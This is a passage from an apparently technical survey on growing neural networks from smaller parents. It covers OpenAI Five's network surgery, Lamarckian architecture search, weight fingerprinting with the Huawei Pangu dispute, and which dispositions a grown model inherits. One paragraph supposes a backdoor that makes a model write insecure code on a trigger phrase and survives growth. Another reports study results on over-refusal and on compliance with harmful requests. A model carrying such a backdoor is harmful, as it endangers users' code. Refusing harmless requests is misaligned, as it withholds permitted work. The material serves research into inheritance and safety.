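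Symmetry can't explain everything, because shrinking the parent's weights improved results even when noise had already made the new units different. The paper on shrink-zero-perturb found that children grown with this method moved further from their starting weights and used more of their dimensions than children grown without shrinking. This fits the idea that strong inherited weights keep a child near its parent's solution. Staying there helps in a short run, but in a long one it may be better to give up part of the inheritance at the start.

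### What the loss can reveal about inheritance

A faster fall in loss is good evidence that the parent's weights contained something useful for predicting the training text, but it doesn't show what that was. Shrink-zero-perturb discards the parent's exact function and still gives a head start, so a child can benefit from its parent's weights without keeping its parent's behaviour.

A smooth loss curve is just as ambiguous. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) grew a model in stages from 2 billion to 120 billion parameters, and after each expansion the loss kept falling from about its previous level. This shows that growth didn't destroy the model's general ability to predict text. But the mixture of training data changed between stages, which makes it hard to compare the loss from one stage to the next. The larger model could also replace many of the behaviours it inherited while its average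 loss kept falling.

A grown network may keep what it inherited even after its head start ends. When a network trained from scratch reaches the same loss, it predicts the text equally well on average, but perhaps in a different way. SPARKLING's grown models had a slightly higher loss than those trained from scratch but were much better at arithmetic.

Average loss is especially insensitive to rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour affects one token in 100,000, and losing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then rises by only 0.00002. Liew and Kato's estimated error was at least 0.0012, which is 60 times as large, so the behaviour could disappear completely without visibly changing the loss curve.

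## One agent carried through twenty changes: OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, an agent that plays the video game Dota 2, is the best-documented case of engineers repeatedly altering and enlarging a network as it trained. OpenAI trained it for ten months, from June 2018 to April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the engineers changed the network or the game more than twenty times without restarting training. They then trained a second agent from scratch on the final design, and it easily beat the first.

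### The agent and its changes

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base in matches that last about 45 minutes. Copies of one network control all five of OpenAI Five's heroes. The network receives about 16,000 numbers describing the game and chooses an action 7.5 times a second. Most of its weights are in an LSTM, a recurrent layer that has a memory because its previous output is part of its next input.

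OpenAI Five learned by reinforcement learning. It played against itself, and training made the actions that led to rewards more likely. It was rewarded for winning and for smaller successes, such as collecting gold. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

The engineers gradually gave the network more information and more control, and the game's maker, Valve, released new versions with different rules. After each such change, OpenAI moved the trained weights into a network that fitted the new design, which it called surgery. These are some of the steps:

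| Date | Parameters afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2018 | 43,436,520 | Training starts |
| August 18 | 43,805,274 | One item-carrying courier per team instead of one per hero |
| August 26 | 156,737,674 | LSTM doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 units |
| October 3 | 156,809,501 | New observation: when a powerful monster will reappear |
| November 28 | 156,221,669 | New item: Divine Rapier |
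| December 14 | 157,650,795 | New action: paying to revive a dead hero, called buyback |
| April 5, 2019 | 158,502,815 | New version of the game |

OpenAI Five grew substantially only once, by a factor of 3.6 on August 26. All the later surgeries together added about 1%, and the one on October 3 added 16 parameters. Training may have started slightly earlier than the table suggests, because OpenAI (2018) wrote in early August that the agent's parameters had been training since June 9, through six major revisions.

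### How surgery worked

When OpenAI added units to an ordinary hidden layer, it gave the new units random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so adding them did not change the network's output at all. Wei and colleagues had used this method in their work on network morphism.

Doubling the LSTM was harder because its units take each other's previous outputs as input. Berner and colleagues write that they could not do this exactly, since random new weights would disturb the old units and zero weights would leave the new units identical. They used small random weights, at the largest scale that didn't noticeably lower the agent's skill rating.

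The algebra does seem to allow an exact version. If each row holds the weights into one group of units and each column the weights out of one, with the old units first, the enlarged recurrent matrix could be

[ W  0 ]
[ R  R ]

where W holds the old weights and R random ones. The old units would then ignore the new ones, and the new ones would differ from each other. The layers above would also need zero weights on the new units.

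A new observation adds an input to the network, so the old and new networks no longer take the same input and can't be the same function of it. But both still start from the same game. If s is the state of the game, E the code that turns it into numbers and π the network, surgery can still ensure that

π′(E′(s)) = π(E(s)) for every s

where the primes mark the versions after surgery. Zero weights on the new input achieve this, just as zero outgoing weights keep a new unit from affecting the output.

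OpenAI also copied parts of the network. At first, the same output layer chose where a hero should move and where it should place a ward, an object that reveals part of the map. Five often placed wards in the direction it seemed to be walking. The engineers replaced the layer with two copies that started with the same weights, one for each job. Each copy gets gradients only from its own decisions, so the two can diverge, as copied experts do when they receive different tokens.

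Even an exact copy of the network can lose skill if the game changes. OpenAI therefore introduced new actions and rules gradually where it could, slowly raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%. When the engineers gave Five control of buyback all at once, Five used it worse than the hand-written rule had. Five then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused buyback, and its overall skill fell significantly. Introducing a change gradually let the engineers watch the skill rating, undo the change if the rating fell, and try again more slowly.

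After each surgery, OpenAI set the learning rate to zero for several hours. This gave Adam's running averages time to adjust to the new network before any weights changed, and let the mix of self-play games settle. OpenAI measured the averages again after growth, whereas Shen and colleagues later calculated what they should be.

Working out where each old weight belonged in the new network took a lot of labour. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this by tracing which inputs reach which weights in each network and comparing the results. When they added 12 observations per hero to the final agent, their method transferred 98.68% of the parameters. They did not resolve how to continue training afterwards without "scrambling transferred weights".

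### Old opponents and leftover parts

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against stored earlier versions, so that it wouldn't forget how to deal with strategies its latest version no longer used. The machines that ran the games used the newest code, so the engineers had to perform every surgery on the stored versions too. If a surgery was inexact, the current agent could recover through training, but the stored versions no longer trained and would remain weaker opponents.

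Playing against old opponents also makes it harder to tell what Five inherited through its weights. If Five forgot how to counter an old strategy, it could start losing to the versions that used that strategy, and training would push it to relearn the counter. So an old skill may have survived because Five kept practising it.

Surgery was much better at adding parts than at removing them, because deleting a part that the network uses changes the function it computes. OpenAI removed some obsolete observations but left others in place and set them to constant values. The network received one observation twice because the engineers had first encoded it badly and couldn't remove the old version.

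One part left over from an early experiment turned out to be harmful. Early in training, OpenAI varied how much the five heroes shared their rewards, a setting called team spirit, and gave the network a list of 128 learned numbers for each of four levels. The engineers soon abandoned the experiment but kept one of the lists as a fixed part of the input. The list was redundant in principle, because an ordinary bias could have the same effect. While debugging a failed surgery, someone replaced the 128 numbers with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. Random changes to the same numbers always made the agent worse.

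Berner and colleagues don't know why zero was special. They suspect that training didn't find the improvement because it raised the win rate but hardly changed the total reward. What was left over from a short experiment was still making the agent lose games well after the experiment ended.

OpenAI's robotics researchers avoided the removal problem by using distillation instead of copying weights. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), they report that distillation works for any new architecture as long as the available actions stay the same, and that the new network starts out almost as good as the old one.

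This kind of transfer can pass on more than skill. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of student from two teachers that played Atari games about equally well, and the students ended up with different scores. They conclude that a teacher's behaviour matters as well as its performance. They also warn that reusing old agents could carry forward undesirable traits, but they didn't test this.

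### Rerun

After retiring Five, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, with random starting weights and the final network and game rules. Computation is in PFlops/s-days, where one unit is a quadrillion operations per second for a day:

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019 | May 18 to July 12, 2019 |
| Computation | 770 ± 50 by the match against OG | 150 ± 5 |
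| LSTM units | 2,048, later 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate | Varied between 0.00005 and 0.000001 | 0.00005, later 0.000005 |
| How far ahead rewards count | 60 seconds, rising to 840 | 180 seconds, rising to 360 |
| Share of rewards pooled by the team | 0.3, rising to 1 | 0.3, rising to 0.8 |

(The main text of the paper gives June 12 as Rerun's end date, but the July date in the appendix fits its statement that the run took two months.)

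Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of Five, after training with about a fifth of the computation. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it, whereas Five had reached a plateau.

Surgery may still have been worth the money. OpenAI needed the ten months of work on Five to arrive at the design and settings that Rerun used. Berner and colleagues estimate that retraining from scratch after each of twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months. They call this a naive comparison, because in practice they would have made fewer changes. On their figures, surgery was cheaper than restarting if restarting would have required more than about five full training runs.

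Rerun's win shows that an agent carried through many changes can end up performing well below what its final design can achieve. Five may have inherited a limit from its earlier training, but there are other possible explanations.

Much of Five's training was on older versions of the game, whereas Rerun trained only on the version in which the two agents played each other. By the last game update in April 2019, Five had trained for 220,076 iterations, 42% of them before its LSTM doubled in size.

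Five and Rerun also had different training settings. OpenAI tested many settings on Five itself because it lacked the resources for separate experiments. In the last days before a tournament in August 2018, the engineers changed the learning rate repeatedly, hoping for a sudden improvement, and they later listed this among the project's bloopers. Rerun followed a simpler schedule based on what they had learned. Five may also have plateaued partly because its final learning rate was a fifth of Rerun's lowest.

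Loss of plasticity is another candidate. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found it in agents trained with the same algorithm as Five when their environments changed. The mechanism remains unclear, according to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

A test published later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023), could have helped here. The test involves freezing the last layers of an agent that has stopped improving and adding new ones whose contribution starts at exactly zero. If the agent then improves, lost plasticity was probably holding it back. This doubled the final score in one Atari game but made no difference in another, because the agent had failed to explore. Nobody reports trying such a test on Five.

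To isolate the effect of inheritance, OpenAI would have needed to give both agents the same settings and repeat the runs. Rerun is good evidence that the whole process left Five worse than it could have been, but with only one run of each kind, it is weak evidence about which part caused this.

### When the order of learning mattered

A long training history can also help. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that enemies can pick up when its owner dies. When OpenAI trained Rerun with the item from the start, the agents fell into a feedback loop that lowered their skill. When OpenAI banned the item, they kept improving.

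Five had no such trouble. Berner and colleagues suggest this is because it first encountered the item after team spirit had risen to 1, when all five heroes shared every reward. An item that can suddenly change hands makes rewards less predictable, which may have stopped the newer agents from learning how good their position was. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the item clearly affected agents with different histories differently.

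Five's style of play is the closest the project comes to evidence about dispositions. At first, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which constantly delivered healing items. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), this led Five to develop a "signature high-pressure playstyle", since its heroes could keep attacking without going home to recover. OpenAI removed the extra couriers in August 2018. Yet Berner and colleagues write that Five's style moved closer to human play but kept many characteristics learned early on, and that Five still relied heavily on large group battles.

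The rewards may have favoured aggressive play all along, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge, and so may the game itself. Five's aggression is therefore not clear evidence of a habit that persisted after its cause was removed and the network grew. Rerun would make a good comparison because it never had the extra couriers, but Berner and colleagues describe only Five's playing style.

They did compare the two agents' estimates of their chance of winning, which each agent makes continuously during a game. They had successive versions of Rerun make these estimates for Five's first game against OG. As Rerun trained, its estimates converged on Five's, even though the two shared no trained weights. This was a single game, but it shows that similar training can make unrelated networks closely resemble each other.

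### Lamarckian architecture search

OpenAI carried one agent through a series of changes chosen by people. In *Efficient Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search via Lamarckian Evolution*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) used a program, LEMONADE (unrelated to *LEMON*), that randomly changes a population of networks and keeps the best. It searches for image classifiers that are both accurate and small. Each new network starts with its parent's trained weights, so they named the method after Lamarck's theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life.

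It begins with four simple networks and repeats these steps for 100 generations:

1. Pick parents at random, favouring those of a size that is rare in the population.
2. Make many children by applying random changes to the parents.
3. Choose some of the children, again favouring rare sizes, and train only those, for 20 passes through the data.
4. Keep every network, old or new, that no other network beats on one goal while at least matching it on the rest.

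In the last step, for example, a network with 100,000 parameters and an error of 8% survives alongside one with 200,000 parameters and an error of 6%. A network with 200,000 parameters and an error of 9% does not, because both of the others have lower error and are no larger. Counting a network's parameters takes almost no computation, but the program has to train the network to measure its error, so it uses size to decide which children to train.

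Three of LEMONADE's six possible changes enlarge the network without altering its function. They insert a layer, widen one, or add a connection that skips layers. The other three remove a layer or connection, remove some of a layer's units, or replace a layer with a type that needs less computation. These three can't always preserve the function exactly, so the child network copies the parent's weights for the unaffected layers, and the affected layers train for five passes to imitate the parent. Giving up exactness lets LEMONADE undo earlier decisions, which OpenAI's surgery could rarely do.

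One search took 80 days of processor time, compared with 2,000 for the earlier search that produced NASNet, a well-known family of image classifiers. The table gives errors on CIFAR-10 after identical training. The random search trained networks of random design for the same amount of time as LEMONADE. Sizes within a row are only roughly equal:

| Approximate parameters | LEMONADE | Random search | NASNet | MobileNet V2 (designed by hand) |
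|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8.9% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| 200,000 | 5.5% | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| 900,000 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 3 million | 3.6% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.8% |

LEMONADE's advantage is clear for small networks and nearly disappears for large ones, except against random search. The saving in computation isn't all due to inheritance, since the two searches differ in many ways. A version of LEMONADE in which every child starts with random weights is a better test of inheritance, and it found worse networks.

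Inheritance helps because 20 passes are too few to train a good network from scratch, while a tenth-generation network benefits from about 200 passes. But inheritance also makes the selection somewhat unfair, because a network may score well thanks to its ancestors' training rather than its own design.

Elsken and colleagues therefore discarded the inherited weights at the end and trained every network in the table from scratch for 600 passes. Like Rerun, the final networks kept only the design that the lineage had helped to find.

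## Recognising the parent in the child's weights

OpenAI's engineers knew where Five's weights had come from because they had transferred them, but anyone who downloads two finished models has only the weights to go by. Those are usually enough to recognise the parent of an upcycled model, and at least one method can trace a stacked model layer by layer. A match shows where the child's weights came from but gives little information about how the child behaves.

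### How a weight fingerprint works

A weight fingerprint is a set of numbers, calculated from a model's weights, that changes little during training but differs between models that started from different random weights. To compare two models, a researcher calculates each layer's fingerprint, works out which layers correspond, and checks whether the fingerprints are more alike than those of unrelated models.

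That last check is essential because unrelated models can look very similar. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ten independently trained models of about 7 billion parameters with one another. With REEF, an older method that compares internal activations, the pairs had an average similarity of 42%, and some scored over 95%. With their own method, the average was 0.5% and the maximum 1.5%. A similarity of 40% would therefore be strong evidence of a relationship if measured with their method, but no evidence if measured with REEF.

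*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) gives a reason why traces of the parent can survive long training. An engineer can reorder or rotate the entries of a transformer's main vector without changing the output, as long as every matrix that reads from or writes to the vector changes to match. The loss is the same for every such orientation, so gradients don't push the network from one to another, and it roughly keeps the orientation set by its random starting weights. The argument is only approximate for Adam, which scales each weight's update separately, but the paper's method for identifying related models still worked after trillions of tokens of further training.

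Zhang and Goldstein start with the embedding tables. For the tokens that both vocabularies contain, they find the rotation that best turns one table into the other, and then the reordering of entries closest to that rotation. A score c measures how close it is, and its maximum is the vector's width, n. For unrelated models, the probability of a score this high is at most about

p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

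where n! is the number of possible orders. With a width of 896, c has to exceed about 102 before the formula gives any evidence of a relationship.

They tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model of that width from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced its embedding table with zeros and trained the model with a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, too low to show anything. After 12 billion it was 326, which gives a p of about 10 to the power of −20,806. The new embeddings had evidently adapted to the orientation of the old layers. (Nobody should take such a tiny p literally, since it assumes that unrelated models have completely random orientations.)

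Zeng and colleagues also use the embedding tables to match the entries of the two models' main vectors, then compare the query and key matrices layer by layer. Other methods compare singular values, which rotation doesn't change. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) reports an F1 score of up to 0.987 with this approach, where F1 accounts for both missed relatives and false alarms. That score pools all the paper's comparisons, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is on grown models alone.

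### What growth does to the match

When a network is widened by copying, some entries of the parent's main vector have several counterparts in the child. A one-to-one match can find only one counterpart for each entry, but that should still be enough to recognise the parent. Learned maps such as LiGO's mix entries together, which is probably harder to trace because no reordering undoes it. The tests below include no widened models, so both expectations remain untested.

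Upcycling leaves the embeddings and attention blocks unchanged at first, so most methods for recognising the parent use these weights. Alibaba upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE from a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters, and Zhang and Goldstein found that the entries of its main vector were still in their original order.

Stacking keeps each layer's weights but changes its position. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculate one value per layer and stretch the shorter model's series to the length of the longer one. This goes wrong for SOLAR, which repeats Mistral 7B's middle layers:

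| SOLAR layer | Mistral layer it came from | Position that stretching compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 8.3 |
| 24 | 24 | 16.2 |
| 25 | 9 | 16.8 |
| 36 | 20 | 24.1 |
| 48 | 32 | 32 |

Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other is safer. Zhang and Goldstein did this with the value matrices and recovered SOLAR's layout, while REEF gave only a blurred pattern. Zeng and colleagues also compare all the layers, but then pair each layer of the shallower model with a different layer of the deeper one. For SOLAR, that would leave 16 layers unpaired, though the other 32 should still match well.

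Layer matching also works when the child is smaller than its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* traces each layer of two small Llama 3.2 models to the layer of Llama 3.1 8B that it came from.

### Tests on grown and upcycled models

Zeng and colleagues ran the largest test that includes upcycled models. It had 90 unrelated pairs and 60 pairs of a base model and its descendant, ten of them upcycled. The table shows the share of descendants that each method recognised when the threshold let through at most 1% of the unrelated pairs, which in practice means none of the 90:

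| Method | Upcycled | Long continued training, same shape | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HuRef, an earlier method by some of the same researchers | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| Spread of attention weights, from Yoon and colleagues | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| REEF | 0% | 20% | 30% |

AWM found much more similarity between upcycled models and their parents than between unrelated models. The published scores imply a similarity of about 42% for the upcycled model least like its parent, while no unrelated pair exceeded 1.5%. But the sample included only ten upcycled models. Six of them descend from Llama 2 7B, and three of those six are fine-tuned versions of the other three. Even ten independent successes would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as about a quarter. None of the 60 descendants was grown in depth.

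Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models with one another and found every relationship they knew of, including those between two upcycled models and their parents. Including SOLAR, three grown models have been matched to their parents without an error.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, got the opposite result with SOLAR. Their tool samples a small part of each model's weights and doesn't try to align models of different depths. It labelled SOLAR "no match" and reported the difference in layer count. They call this result honest, but the tool has a separate label for insufficient evidence, and someone who saw only "no match" would wrongly conclude that SOLAR was unrelated to Mistral.

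The tool's headline result, no errors on 13 related models and 107 unrelated pairs, excludes SOLAR. The 13 models were fine-tuned, merged or further trained without changing shape. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, also separated 21 related pairs from 24 unrelated ones perfectly, but their method requires both models to have the same width and number of layers. Zhang and Goldstein's perfect score on LeaFBench, a public benchmark, was also on a set without depth-grown models. These results show that fingerprints survive further training, but not whether the methods work on grown models.

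### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters. Days later, a group called HonestAGI published the paper in which Yoon and colleagues claim that Huawei upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch.

Their evidence is the spread of the attention weights. They calculate the standard deviation of the query matrix's weights in each layer, which gives a series of numbers from the bottom of the network to the top. They do the same for the key, value and output matrices, then correlate each series with the other model's. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar patterns.

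Huawei denied the claim on July 5. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. By then HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it, though an archived copy remained.

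HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost. Huawei acknowledged in a statement that the model drew on other open-source code, as Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, which developers often do legitimately, but it doesn't show that Huawei reused weights.

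Pangu's correlation of 0.927 is roughly what upcycling would produce, but it isn't extreme enough to rule out coincidence. Yoon and colleagues checked their method on only one model documented as upcycled, Qwen1.5-MoE. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored about 0.9, though most of these models presumably don't share weights, since they come in many sizes. In Zeng and colleagues' larger test, even lightly fine-tuned models, whose correlation with their base is almost 1, scored only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. If Zeng's version of the statistic matches Yoon's, and the average unrelated pair scores anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, then 0.927 is 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations above that average, close to the average of 1.4 for known upcycled models.

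Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, criticise the statistic for a different reason. In their tests on more than 110 model pairs, it often failed to distinguish unrelated models from models of different sizes in the same series. This matters less for the Pangu claim, because models in the same series usually don't descend from one another either, and the statistic did give high scores to models with a shared base. Their replacement, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared weights, is closely related to the original statistic, because it is proportional to the standard deviation if the weights average zero. Its better results may come mostly from including the feed-forward matrices.

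Later work hasn't settled the question. Zhang and Goldstein include Pangu in their 25 models but list it under "unclear origin" and give no verdict in the main text. Zeng and colleagues cite the controversy as a reason for their work, but Pangu isn't among their 150 pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun HonestAGI's calculation, although it is simple and both models' weights were public.

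A strong match by AWM or by Zhang and Goldstein's method would be much better evidence of descent than a correlation of 0.927. The experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B suggests that Pangu's different tokenizer wouldn't necessarily prevent such a match. A failure to match would be less informative, because Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as were used in any continued training in Zeng and colleagues' test. For now, the published evidence justifies suspicion but doesn't establish that Pangu descends from Qwen.

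### Matching weights and different behaviour

Even an undisputed match may come from the parent's random starting weights rather than from anything it learned. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and training each set once on general web text and once on mathematical text. Models with the same starting weights matched even when their training data differed, but models that shared only their training data did not. A child stacked from a barely trained parent could therefore be easy to recognise, even though the parent had hardly any dispositions to pass on.

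A model can also still match its parent after losing what the parent learned. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to the embedding table of Llama 3.2 3B. Their matching score stayed at 99% of its maximum, but the model's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 54% to 26%, about the same as guessing.

Models can also behave alike without sharing any weights. Thakur and Khoury's method correctly classifies a distilled student as unrelated to the teacher it imitates. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that models trained on the same data but sharing no weights made predictions at least as similar as those of fine-tuned models and their bases, though this was based on only three pairs of each kind. Testing whether a grown model still refuses what its parent refused requires giving both models the same requests.

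## Which behaviours and dispositions pass to the larger model

A child that starts as an exact copy of its parent has all of the parent's dispositions. Further training changes some of them but not others, and nobody can yet reliably predict which. For now, these conclusions rest on a short mathematical argument and experiments on related questions. Literature searches have found no study that gives a parent and its grown child the same requests to see whether refusals, biases, a persona or a planted behaviour have survived, though one may exist.

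### What an exact start guarantees

If a child model gives the same next-token probabilities as its parent for every input, and both run with the same settings, the two are equally likely to show any given behaviour.

Function-preserving growth also passes on dispositions that nobody has noticed. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the parent that makes it write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Even if the engineer who widens the model doesn't know the phrase and no test input contains it, the child still has the backdoor, because it computes the same function as the parent on every input, including untested ones.

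Rounding weakens this slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. This affects individual answers much more than how often a behaviour occurs.

A more serious limit is that the equality covers how the child responds but not how it learns. If a little fine-tuning makes the parent stop refusing dangerous requests, the child may take more or less fine-tuning to do the same.

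An inexact child is not guaranteed to keep its parent's behaviours, even at the start. It could lose a backdoor, for instance, without any visible effect on its loss or benchmark scores. Repeating layers can also create traits that the parent never had. When an operator barely changes the outputs, as KT's choice of layers seems to have done for Mi:dm 2.0, strong and common dispositions probably survive, because removing them would take a large change in the output probabilities. Rare ones are much less certain to survive.

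### Dispositions the parent doesn't have yet

Engineers mostly grow base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Companies usually teach a model to refuse requests in a later phase called post-training, so a larger model grown from a base model can't inherit refusals taught in that phase. SOLAR and the instruction-following version of *LLaMA Pro*'s model both got their instruction training after growth, so neither inherited the behaviour of an existing chat model.

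In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 openly available models on four safety benchmarks. Llama models tended to refuse harmless requests too often, while DeepSeek and Qwen models more often complied with harmful ones. These tendencies were stable within each family across sizes and generations, so Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that post-training shapes them more than architecture does.

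Companies often train the different sizes in a model family separately, so a large model can have the same refusal habits as a small one even if none of its weights came from the small one. Someone could easily mistake this resemblance for inheritance. Models in a family also usually share much of their pretraining data as well as their post-training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

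Base models do have other dispositions. *Inherited Weights* (2026) argues that a model's associations, cultural defaults and opinions come from its pretraining text, and that a new model built from it keeps them even under a different label. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tests part of this idea without changing model size, using requests such as asking a model to choose a random popular butterfly. A bias counts as deep if the model still shows it when the request is framed differently.

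Deep biases in the fine-tuned model were more likely to match the pretrained model's preferences. For example, both versions favoured the monarch butterfly, a bias with a depth score of 0.93. The choice of big cat, a shallower bias with a score of 0.49, changed from lion to tiger. If growth is exact, a base model's preference for monarch butterflies could plausibly persist through both growth and post-training, though the experiment involved no growth.

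An engineer could also grow a chat model that has already learned to refuse some requests. If the growth method preserved the model's function exactly, the larger model would refuse the same requests at first. Whether it kept refusing them would depend on the continued training.

### What grown models retained after training

Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, shows that matching the smaller model's outputs at the start can do little to protect what the larger model inherits. Lok trained a 12-layer parent language model with 253 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then added 36 layers on top to make a child with 857 million. Each new layer was a copy of an old one, and its contribution was multiplied by a gate, a number that started at zero. On a test batch, the outputs of parent and child differed by 0.00.

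Lok then froze all the old weights and trained only the new layers and their gates, on text from books. The larger model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 25.9 to between 92 and 93 in three runs, which is an increase in loss of about 1.3. When Lok went on to train it on computer code, its perplexity on the books rose from 28 to 481.

The child still had all of the parent's weights, unchanged, and setting the 36 gates back to zero would have restored the parent's function exactly. So a child can keep all of its parent's weights and still behave quite differently, because the new layers change what the old ones produce.

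Lok also counted the independent ways the new layers could change the output. There were 36 both before and after the training, so a lack of capacity didn't cause the forgetting. Lok didn't give the 12-layer parent the same training on its own, so the experiment can't show whether growth reduced or increased the forgetting.

Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, got a much better result by growing width instead. They took Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, copied every hidden unit in its feed-forward blocks and halved the outgoing weights, which is Net2Net's rule. They then trained only the copies, which also deals with the symmetry problem because one unit in each pair changes and the other doesn't. The new tasks were translation, science questions, mathematical problems and entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

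Adila and colleagues tested what the child retained using WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which each question has two possible answers. When they trained only the copies, WinoGrande accuracy stayed within about 2% of its original level, and the child learned most of the new tasks about as well as a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or entailment reduced WinoGrande accuracy to nearly zero. They saw the same pattern in a model about four times as large.

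The paper describes the collapse as a loss of knowledge, but guessing on WinoGrande would give 50%, so a score near zero more likely means that the model had stopped answering in the expected form. If so, the experiment comes closer to measuring a disposition than it seems to, because fine-tuning on a narrow task changed how the model responded to unrelated questions, and freezing the parent's weights largely prevented this.

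For each task, Adila and colleagues identified the ten most important attention heads and summed their average outputs into a single vector. After training on entailment, the grown child's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original model's, compared with 0.28 after ordinary fine-tuning. After training on translation, the figures were 0.76 and 0.58. But only five of the grown child's ten most important heads were the same as the original model's.

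They then tried new layers that started at zero, again with the old weights frozen. This time the child forgot severely, and adding more layers made the forgetting worse. This agrees with Lok's result but seems to contradict *LLaMA Pro*, which succeeded with a similar construction.

*LLaMA Pro* measured what the larger model retained from LLaMA 2 after the new blocks were trained on code and mathematics. The average score over five general tests was 58.3 for LLaMA 2 and 58.6 for the larger model. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, barely changed, from 38.8 to 39.0. Perplexity on two versions of a general text-prediction test rose slightly, from 3.39 to 3.46 and from 4.13 to 4.30.

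Several differences might explain the conflict. *LLaMA Pro* grew its model by a factor of about 1.2, while Lok's factor was 3.4. Its learning rate was one fifth of that in Adila and colleagues' experiments, and its parent model was far larger than Lok's. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

The same construction didn't always leave the TruthfulQA score unchanged. When the researchers applied it to Mistral 7B and trained the new blocks on code and mathematics, the score improved from 42.6 to 48.3. A model's tendency to repeat falsehoods can therefore shift even when the new training text has little to do with them.

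*LLaMA Pro* also contains the most direct comparison of how a parent and its grown child behave. The researchers had the child answer general questions, then checked how likely the parent thought each token was, given the question and the child's answer up to that point:

| Rank of the child's token in the parent's predictions | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| First | 92.6% |
| Second or third | 6.8% |
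| Lower | 0.7% |

This is close agreement, but it could hide an important change in disposition. If one model starts its answer with "Sorry" and the other with "Sure", that single token decides whether the request is refused. Given an answer that begins with "Sorry", the parent will probably predict the rest of the refusal well, so the comparison would count one disagreement in a long answer. Both models were also base models, which rarely refuse requests, so there was little refusal behaviour to lose.

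Freezing may deserve more of the credit for retention than growth does. In a test with legal text, *LLaMA Pro* compared its method with two ways of training LLaMA 2 that don't deepen it. One updates all the weights. The other, LoRA, freezes them and learns a correction of limited complexity for each matrix:

| Method | Average of five general tests | Spotting unfair contract terms |
|---|---|---|
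| Parent before legal training | 58.26 | not reported |
| Eight new blocks, old ones frozen | 56.70 | 75.11 |
| All weights trained | 55.01 | 70.63 |
| LoRA | 58.15 | 65.34 |

LoRA preserved more of the parent's general ability than growth did, but taught the model less about contracts. So the child in the second row kept its abilities at least partly because its old weights couldn't change.

People who grow a model to save computation normally train every weight, so these results are probably too optimistic for them. In one set of runs, Lok trained every weight and mixed some Wikipedia text into the new data. Perplexity on Wikipedia still rose from 25.9 to about 126, but Lok chose those settings to destroy the old function, so the runs don't represent ordinary practice.

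### How dispositions change without growth

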